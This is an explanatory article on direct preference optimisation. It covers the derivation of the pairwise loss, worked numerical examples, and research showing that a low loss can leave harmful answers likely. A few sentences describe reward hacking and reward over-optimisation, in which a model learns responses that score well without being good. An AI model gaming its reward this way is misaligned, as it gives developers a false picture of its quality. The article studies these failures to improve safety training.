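# Direct preference optimisation: how the pairwise loss works and where it fails for safety

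## Background: how language models are trained on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model from before training as the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and it is now a common stage in training openly released models. Developers use it to improve answers and to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

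The training signal depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected response's. Both responses can therefore become less likely while training appears to go well. Other responses then become more likely, and which responses these are matters a good deal for a model that should refuse dangerous requests.

### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

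A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

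The model's next-token probabilities are all positive and sum to one. The software that runs the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If training lowers only the middle logit, from 1 to −1, the probabilities become 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. The other two tokens become more likely, even though their logits did not change, because the softmax now divides by a smaller sum.

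A response y to a prompt x is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is a product: the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With π standing for the model and T for the number of tokens,

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

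Logarithms are needed in practice because the probability of a whole response can be too small to compute with easily. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ but a log probability of about −45. Because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, long responses tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones, and one very unlikely token can greatly lower the total for an otherwise ordinary response.

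As with single tokens, the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability that one response loses goes to others. A training pair contains only two of the many possible responses. If both become less likely, the probability they lose goes to responses outside the pair, which no labeller compared with either of them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Training first raises the probability that a language model assigns to each next token in a very large body of ordinary text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of training to a smaller collection of prompts with good responses written by people or stronger models. It raises the log probability of each response and includes no examples of what to avoid.

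A preference pair consists of a preferred response, y+, and a dispreferred response, y−, to the same prompt. In safety training, for example, the prompt might ask how to break into a neighbour's house; y+ would be a refusal, and y− would be an explanation of how to force the lock. One advantage of pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues point out, is that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response themselves.

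Pairs are on-policy when their responses come from the model in training, and off-policy when they come from other models, people or an older dataset. The distinction is slightly blurred in practice, because pairs that developers sampled from the model before training become less typical of its current output as it trains.

To turn judgements into something that a training algorithm can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a numerical reward, r(x, y), and makes the chance that a judge prefers y+ to y− depend only on the difference between the rewards:

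P(y+ over y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we cannot learn how good a response is in absolute terms from any number of comparisons. DPO inherits this limitation. The preference model also puts everyone's judgements on one scale, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that assuming uniform preferences often biases training towards the majority.

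Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that Rafailov and colleagues wanted to simplify, estimates the rewards explicitly. Developers sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model and ask people to choose between them. They then train a separate reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that preferred responses score higher. Finally they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the frozen copy of the fine-tuned model:

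maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In the three-token example, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.15, while the divergence of the old from the new is 0.25. In RLHF the trained model's own probabilities weight the sum, so a response the model no longer gives contributes nothing to it directly. The constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

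This process takes a lot of computation. Gradients can't pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, so developers need a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and must generate fresh responses throughout training. Liu and colleagues note that PPO also needs a critic, an additional model that estimates how much reward to expect. They list instability and reward hacking among the drawbacks. In reward hacking, the language model learns to produce responses that score well without being good.

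### How DPO spread

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop are unnecessary, because the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model can serve as its reward. Training then uses a single loss over a fixed set of pairs. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method beat PPO at steering the sentiment of generated text and matched or exceeded existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

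DPO's timing helped its adoption. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most models described as aligned had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Finding suitable data and settings for DPO took until about the autumn, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a wave of open research. DPO is also simple to implement, since the core of the loss fits in four lines of code. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log probabilities once and store them, which by Lambert's estimate cuts peak memory use by about half. Cheap labels from language models also helped. UltraFeedback was the first prominent open dataset of preferences judged by a language model, and most users of DPO now rely on preferences from a strong model.

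Rafailov and colleagues' outline samples both responses from the reference model, so the pairs start out on-policy. But they expected that people would want to reuse public datasets. Where the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models. Developers have since used both on-policy pairs and pairs from other models, even within one family of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 with fine-tuning, then DPO on on-policy preference data, then reinforcement learning. OLMo 2's successor relies heavily on other developers' models for its preference data.

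### DPO in the training recipes of 2025 and 2026

That successor, Olmo 3, is unusually well documented because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines of models. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through the same training stages.

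| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.3 million examples | about 2.2 million examples |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 259,922 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 172,000 prompts |

In the last stage, programs check mathematical answers, code and compliance with instructions, while a language model scores general chat. The developers dropped the KL penalty from this stage.

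For the Think pairs, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote every preferred response, and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote every dispreferred one. The label records which model is stronger, not a judgement of each response. For Instruct, the developers added 10,000 multi-turn conversations, as well as pairs that a GPT model had judged.

One comparison suggests why Ettinger and colleagues kept DPO. Starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to contrast those responses with the weak ones, the average rose to 72.9. Since imitating the preferred responses lowered the average, the gain must come from the contrast. However, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions,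 fell from 79.7 to 75.2 with DPO. In a further test, reinforcement learning reached an average of 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 without it, though with only one run each.

DPO was also sensitive to the data. The developers made an early set of Instruct pairs from uniformly strong models, but it worked no better than the older OLMo 2 pairs, and they suspect that the two responses in each pair were too similar in quality. More pairs did not always help. Scores on different tasks peaked at different amounts of training and then declined, so the team tuned the dataset size. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the variety of answers fell more at the DPO stage in Instruct than in Think.

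Olmo 3 is unusual in using preference training. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent open models built for reasoning skip it, though SmolLM3 is another exception. Lambert, an Olmo 3 developer, adds two more users of DPO from late 2025. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines it with another preference loss in a single offline stage, and Liquid AI's LFM2 applies a length-normalised version before a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert hypothesises that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He cites no recipe for a closed model, so we cannot tell from his lecture whether developers of closed models use DPO, or at which stage.

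### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success

Prompts from three safety datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) make up about 6 per cent of the Olmo 3 Think pairs and about 10 per cent of the Instruct pairs. Researchers usually judge whether safety training works by two rates. The refusal rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer, according to a stated judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Many attack prompts are jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get an answer that the model would refuse to give to a plain request, for instance by wrapping the request in fiction.

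A model can give a useless or harmless answer when it doesn't refuse, so a falling refusal rate does not by itself mean more harmful answers. Attack success rates from different judges are not directly comparable, because a lenient judge and a strict one will count the same answers differently.

The DPO stage had no consistent effect on Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score, where higher is better. The score rose slightly for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, from 64.8 to 65.3, and for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, from 89.5 to 89.9, but fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

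## How the DPO loss is derived and what one update does

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective can be written as a formula containing the reward. Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model.

### From the reward objective to the loss

The KL divergence is an average over the trained model's own responses, so it combines with the reward into a single average. For one prompt x, training should maximise the average, over responses y from the model π, of

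r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Now take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(x, y) / β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If we solve this definition for r and substitute it into the objective, the objective becomes

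β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the best possible model for this reward and β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes it as the reference model "tilted by exponentiated reward".

A smaller β makes the optimal policy favour higher-reward responses more strongly. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. The higher-reward response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

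The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and nobody can compute it. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

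P(y+ over y−) = σ( β · log(π*(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − β · log(π*(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) )

We don't know π*, so the last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place (θ stands for its parameters) and looks for the parameters that make the recorded judgements most probable. For one pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above:

L = −log σ( β · log(π_θ(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) )

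DPO minimises the average of L over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are the same, so every implicit reward is zero.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they then produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. Each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one implicit reward. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a positive probability, which a softmax guarantees.

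### One number per pair

The four log probabilities in the loss combine into a single number, the DPO logit:

u = β · [ (log π_θ(y+ | x) − log π_θ(y− | x)) − (log π_ref(y+ | x) − log π_ref(y− | x)) ]

The first bracket is the trained model's log-probability gap and the second is the reference model's. The loss is then −log σ(u), or equivalently log(1 + exp(−u)). This is logistic regression with one input per pair, where y+ is always labelled the winner. An ordinary reward model is also trained by logistic regression, on the difference between two scores. DPO computes those scores from the language model's own log probabilities.

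The loss has no term for how likely y+ is, because u depends only on how far the gap has moved. As a result, some very poor models can reach a low loss.

### What the equivalence with reinforcement learning assumes

Minimising the DPO loss gives the same model as RLHF with a perfect reward model, provided several conditions hold, including ideal data and a flexible enough model.

People's judgements must follow the Bradley-Terry model, but *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that real comparisons may not. It also links the speed of learning to how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect different responses. The dataset must also be large enough to show what share of judges would prefer each response, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

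The derivation also assumes that π can be any probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then learns the nearest reward function the model can represent, where distance depends on how often each comparison appears in the data.

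Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. All three start equally likely. The model has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, A usually wins and the loss is lowest at some positive θ. At θ = 0.1, the probability of A has risen from 33.3 to 36.7 per cent, while that of B, the best response, has fallen to 30.1 per cent. The average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97, although every label came from the true rewards. RLHF with the true reward could not end up there, because the starting point scores higher.

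A model with one parameter shows only that this can happen, and the analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the fitted reward is no longer limited to what the model can express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

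### What one update does

Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(−u) · [ ∇log π_θ(y+ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y− | x) ]

The factor σ(−u) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one minus the probability of the recorded judgement under the implicit rewards, so it is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

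| DPO logit u | Implied chance that a judge prefers y+ | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| 0 (start of training) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |

"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model strongly favours y−. The weight shrinks as the gap moves in favour of y+, even if y− is still the likelier response.

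Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight essential. They tried an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of y+ and lowers that of y− without the weight. When used to summarise forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to the unlimited pressure to make y− less likely. In DPO, that pressure weakens as u grows.

The bracket in the gradient contains two terms of equal weight, one raising log π_θ(y+) and the other lowering log π_θ(y−). If the model stored a separate logit for each complete response, an update would always make y+ more likely, because its logit would rise, the logit of y− would fall by the same amount, and all others would stay the same. But a language model computes both probabilities from the same parameters, so changing the probability of one response also affects the other.

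To see the consequence, write g+ and g− for the gradients of the two log probabilities. After a small step, the log probabilities change approximately in proportion to

- for y+: ‖g+‖² − g+ · g−
- for y−: g+ · g− − ‖g−‖²

The dot product g+ · g− measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same direction. If it is larger than ‖g+‖², the part of the update that lowers y− reduces the probability of y+ by more than the part that raises y+ increases it. For example, with g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), the changes in the log-probabilities of y+ and y− are proportional to −1 and −3. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them widens because the difference between the two changes is proportional to ‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. A sufficiently small step therefore lowers the loss on the pair even when it lowers the probability of y+, which tends to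 happen when the two responses are similar.

### A lower loss with the wrong response still ahead

The DPO logit can also improve a good deal while the model continues to prefer the wrong response. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives y+ a log probability of −120 and y− one of −100. The reference gap is −20. Training narrows the gap to −10, so

u = 0.1 × (−10 − (−20)) = 1

and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. Yet a gap of −10 means that y− is still about 22,000 times as likely as y+. To bring the two level, training would have to reduce the loss to 0.127, and by then the weight on the pair would be down to 0.12.

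Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference model favours y− by c in log probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). This threshold approaches zero as c grows.

It would be wrong to conclude that training has simply stopped too early in the example. A DPO logit of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers y+. If 73 per cent of judges really do prefer it, the loss averaged over their judgements is at its minimum, and widening the gap further would raise it. Chen and colleagues derive the gap that perfect training would reach when a share α of judges prefers y+:

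trained gap = reference gap + log(α / (1 − α)) / β

With β = 0.1 and a reference gap of −20, agreement among 75 per cent of judges gives a trained gap of −9, so y− stays ahead. With 90 per cent agreement the gap becomes +2. Perfect RLHF gives the same numbers, because the penalty for leaving the reference model is the same. (Most datasets record one label per pair and so do not reveal α, and the loss on a single label keeps falling for as long as the gap widens.)

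*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to argue for a stronger conclusion, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the best RLHF model ranks y+ above y− on every pair. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result, in which both methods have the same optimum whichever response that optimum ranks higher. It is also hard to reconcile with the derivation, which uses only the difference between the rewards and never the final ranking. Yang and colleagues are right, though, that if the reference model is poor enough, the optimal model still ranks y− above y+, and they acknowledge that this is true of RLHF as well. To fix this, they propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours models that rank y+ first.

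If the reference model strongly favours a harmful answer over the refusal it is paired with, the harmful answer can still be more likely than the refusal after training, even when the loss on that pair is low.

### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

Chen and colleagues measured how often models rank pairs wrongly. Their measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs for which a model gives y+ at least as high a probability as y−. They tested more than a dozen open models of up to about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs from each of six preference datasets. Since long responses have lower probabilities and preferred responses are often longer, they also calculated a length-normalised version, which uses the average log probability per token.

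Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60 per cent. Two families allow a comparison of models before and after DPO, on the test pairs of Anthropic's helpfulness data and on the AlpacaFarm validation set:

| Model | Anthropic, plain | Anthropic, length-normalised | AlpacaFarm, plain | AlpacaFarm, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B, before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
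| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO barely changed the rankings. Scores were low except on one synthetic dataset, where most models had length-normalised accuracies above 90 per cent. But the base version of Llama 2 reached 93.6 per cent on that dataset without any preference training.

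The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how many rankings even perfect training could correct, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a perfectly trained model. They used AlpacaFarm, where several people had judged each pair, and tried values of β from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr, the median ideal accuracy was 99 per cent, while the observed accuracy was 42 per cent. Across the models they examined, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal accuracies are probably too high, because the calculation assumed that when all four judges agreed, 99.9 per cent of people would too. Four judges would agree about half the time even if only 85 per cent of people shared their preference. Still, a more cautious assumption would be unlikely to close the gap.

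These released models may never have trained on the datasets in question, so the team also ran DPO themselves on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using the Anthropic data and three random seeds for each model. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly when validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the gap widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Many more rankings changed only after the model began to overfit.

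Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, which can assign the dispreferred response a much higher log probability than the preferred one. In one of the hardest pairs, a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further tips, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the short reply a log probability 458 higher than the long one. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the ranking changed. Its average loss across three Pythia runs was instead 3.05, up from a starting value of 0.693, so training had widened the gap in favour of the short reply. They found that hard pairs were generally much longer than easy ones, and that labels on the easy pairs were less ambiguous. They recommend better reference models and on-policy pairs.

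A model with low ranking accuracy may still give good answers, because it might never produce either response in a pair, and then their order doesn't affect what users see. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's, by having GPT-4 judge 500 answers from Pythia at various points in training. Both measures rose at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. The researchers suspect that widening the gap between the two responses too far damages abilities the model acquired in its original training.

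The training runs used a single dataset, and the theory covers only the pairs in it. But there is good evidence that DPO can lower its loss without changing which response in a pair the model ranks as more likely, and that developers cannot judge a model's answers from the loss or this ranking alone.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues had judged DPO by the text it produced. In their first experiment, GPT-2-large learned to continue film review openings in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six pairs for each of 25,000 openings, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs across all the methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

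The summarisation experiments used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. Both models did worse on news articles, which neither had been trained on, but DPO still had the higher win rate, at 36 per cent to PPO's 26.

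The dialogue experiment used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred responses in the test set. It did about as well as a method that uses much more computation, generating 128 answers and returning the one a reward model scores highest. The 128-answer method was a rough substitute for PPO, because the only PPO model tested, which came from another group, did no better than the base model. The experiment therefore doesn't properly compare DPO with PPO.

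The results were reasonable evidence for DPO as a method that needs less compute at that scale, and they may understate its performance, since the team used a default β of 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) and hardly tuned it. The team acknowledged that the models were small, that GPT-4's verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions, and that the evidence on unfamiliar prompts was preliminary. The dialogue win rate also dipped slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was reward over-optimisation, in which a model continues to improve on its training objective while its answers get worse.

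## Why very different models can reach the same DPO loss

The DPO loss on a pair of responses depends only on how far the gap between their log-probabilities has moved from its value under the reference model. A given loss therefore fixes the ratio of the two probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. Two models can have the same loss even if one gives the preferred response nearly every time and the other hardly ever does.

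### Three responses and two outcomes

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the model can respond only with refusal A, refusal B or a harmful answer. A labeller preferred A to B, perhaps because A was more polite, and β is 0.1. The table gives the probability of each response under the reference model and under two models that training could produce.

| Model | Refusal A (preferred) | Refusal B (dispreferred) | Harmful answer | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
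|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Refusing model | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Harmful model | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.54 | 1.36 |

In both trained models, A is 50 times as likely as B. In the reference model, A was 1.67 times as likely, so the ratio has grown 30-fold and the DPO logit is 0.1 × log 30 = 0.34 in both cases. Yet the refusing model declines the request 97 per cent of the time, and the harmful model declines it 5 per cent of the time.

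RLHF with the same β would distinguish the two models through its explicit KL penalty, which would subtract 0.05 from the refusing model's average reward and 0.14 from the harmful model's. It would also take account of the harmful answer's reward, which a comparison between two refusals gives no information about. The harmful model is the best RLHF solution only if that reward is 0.39 higher than refusal A's, while the refusing model is best if it is 0.25 lower.

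Staying close to the reference model would not by itself prevent the harmful answer from becoming more likely. Of all the models that make A 50 times as likely as B, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model gives A a probability of 0.717, B 0.014 and the harmful answer 0.268. The harmful answer becomes more likely because the probability that B loses goes to both A and the harmful answer.

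A second comparison would help tell the two models apart. If the dataset also contained a pair with A preferred to the harmful answer, the loss on that pair would be 0.58 for the refusing model and 0.90 for the harmful model. Two ratios determine three probabilities, since the probabilities sum to one. But no dataset can contain enough comparisons to link all the responses a real model could give.

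Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the general case by treating DPO as a classification problem. They set a target probability of 1 − ε, slightly below 1, that y+ beats y−. The loss is then at its lowest whenever

π_θ(y+ | x) = η · π_θ(y− | x), where η = ((1 − ε) / ε)^(1/β) · π_ref(y+ | x) / π_ref(y− | x)

On a graph with one response's probability on each axis, these models form a straight line. It runs from the origin, where both probabilities are zero, to the point where they sum to one. In the paper's example, ε is 1/11, β is 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, which makes η equal to 20. The line includes the point (0.4, 0.02), where both responses are more likely than under the reference model, and the point (0.001, 0.00005), where both are much less likely. With a target of exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but wherever training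 stops, a similar line of models has the same loss.

### One-sided preferences and IPO

The size of the gap can also be a problem when all judges agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if everyone prefers y+, the difference between the two rewards must be infinite, and the optimal model gives y− zero probability, whatever the value of β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) credits this argument to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues).

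Under the formula that Chen and colleagues derived for perfect training, 99 per cent agreement among judges widens the gap by 46 if β is 0.1 and by 4.6 if β is 1. With 99.9 per cent agreement, the figures are 69 and 6.9. A larger β makes the gap smaller at any level of agreement, but the gap still grows without limit as agreement approaches 100 per cent, and a dataset with a single label for each pair always appears to have 100 per cent agreement.

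RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory, but in practice its explicit reward model helps keep training away from it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the view of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that dropping the reward model removes an important source of regularisation, so DPO may end up giving the same response every time.

Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let p be the probability that a judge prefers one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in rewards equals log(p / (1 − p)), which goes to infinity as p approaches 1. IPO replaces this log-odds term with p itself. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a response's reward under IPO is the average probability that a judge prefers it to a response from the reference model, which always lies between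 0 and 1. If τ is the strength of the KL penalty, training can therefore change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/τ).

IPO also has a simple loss on pairs:

L_IPO = (trained gap − reference gap − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap has widened by 5, and it rises if the gap widens further. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

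Asadi and colleagues argue that the squared loss is not essential for a finite optimum. They describe IPO as classification with a target of 62 per cent instead of 100. Conservative DPO keeps DPO's logarithmic loss but sets the target below 100 per cent, and it also has a finite optimum.

However, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the IPO loss keeps the ratio between the responses' probabilities near its reference value but does not keep each probability near its own reference value. In the three-response example with τ = 0.1, the refusing and harmful models both have an IPO loss of 2.56.

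Using a single target for every pair also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues show that IPO can rank all pairs correctly only if the target is large enough to overcome the reference model's worst error. With a target of 5, a pair that starts with a gap of −20 ends at −15, so it is still ranked incorrectly.

Fisch and colleagues point out that extra evidence for a preference can weaken the preference IPO learns. Suppose judges prefer the third of three responses to the second, and the second to the first. With a target gap of 5 for each pair, IPO learns a gap of 10 between the third response and the first. If the dataset also records that the third beats the first, that gap shrinks to 6.7, because the target of 5 now applies to that pair as well.

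### Optima that nearly eliminate the preferred responses

Fisch and colleagues also prove that a model can minimise the DPO loss and still be poor when nothing limits the gap or fixes the absolute probabilities. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A model then minimises the loss if and only if it gives every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero, though training can only approach this limit. The preferred responses can be arbitrarily unlikely, with nearly all the probability on responses outside the dataset. β affects how quickly training approaches such a model but doesn't rule it out.

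In the three-response example, any model that never gives refusal B and sometimes gives refusal A is optimal in this sense. Its KL divergence from the reference can be anywhere between 0.36 and 1.61.

Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic, because datasets often have only one label per pair and models can have billions of parameters. But the theorem shows only that these optima exist. Gradient descent would not reach the bad ones if each response had its own logit and each prompt had one training pair. It can reach them only if responses share parameters.

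The paper therefore looks at a simple case of sharing, a bag-of-words model. Each word has one logit, and the probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities, regardless of their order. For example, suppose the vocabulary is "I", "can", "can't" and "help", all equally likely at the start. The preferred response is "I can't help" and the dispreferred response is "I can help". Their word counts differ only in "can't" and "can", so each DPO update raises the logit of "can't" and lowers that of "can" by the same amount.

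| Change in each logit | "I can't help" | "can't can't can't" | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.1% | 15% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 47% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 75% | 0.44 |

The preferred response becomes slightly more likely and then much less likely, while the loss falls steadily. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training. They also prove that training shifts probability towards texts that repeat the word whose count differs most between the two responses.

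Language models take account of word order, so they won't necessarily produce this kind of nonsense. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) find in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* that the probability can also go to whichever answer was most likely before DPO.

### Reward distillation

To avoid these optima, Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model. They train it on the preference pairs and then train the language model so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the reward model's scores. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

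L = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − u )²

where u is the DPO logit, calculated with y₁ in place of y+ and y₂ in place of y−. The reward model's scores are finite, so the target gap is finite too, and unlike IPO's target it varies from pair to pair. Developers can calculate the scores in advance, which keeps training almost as simple as DPO.

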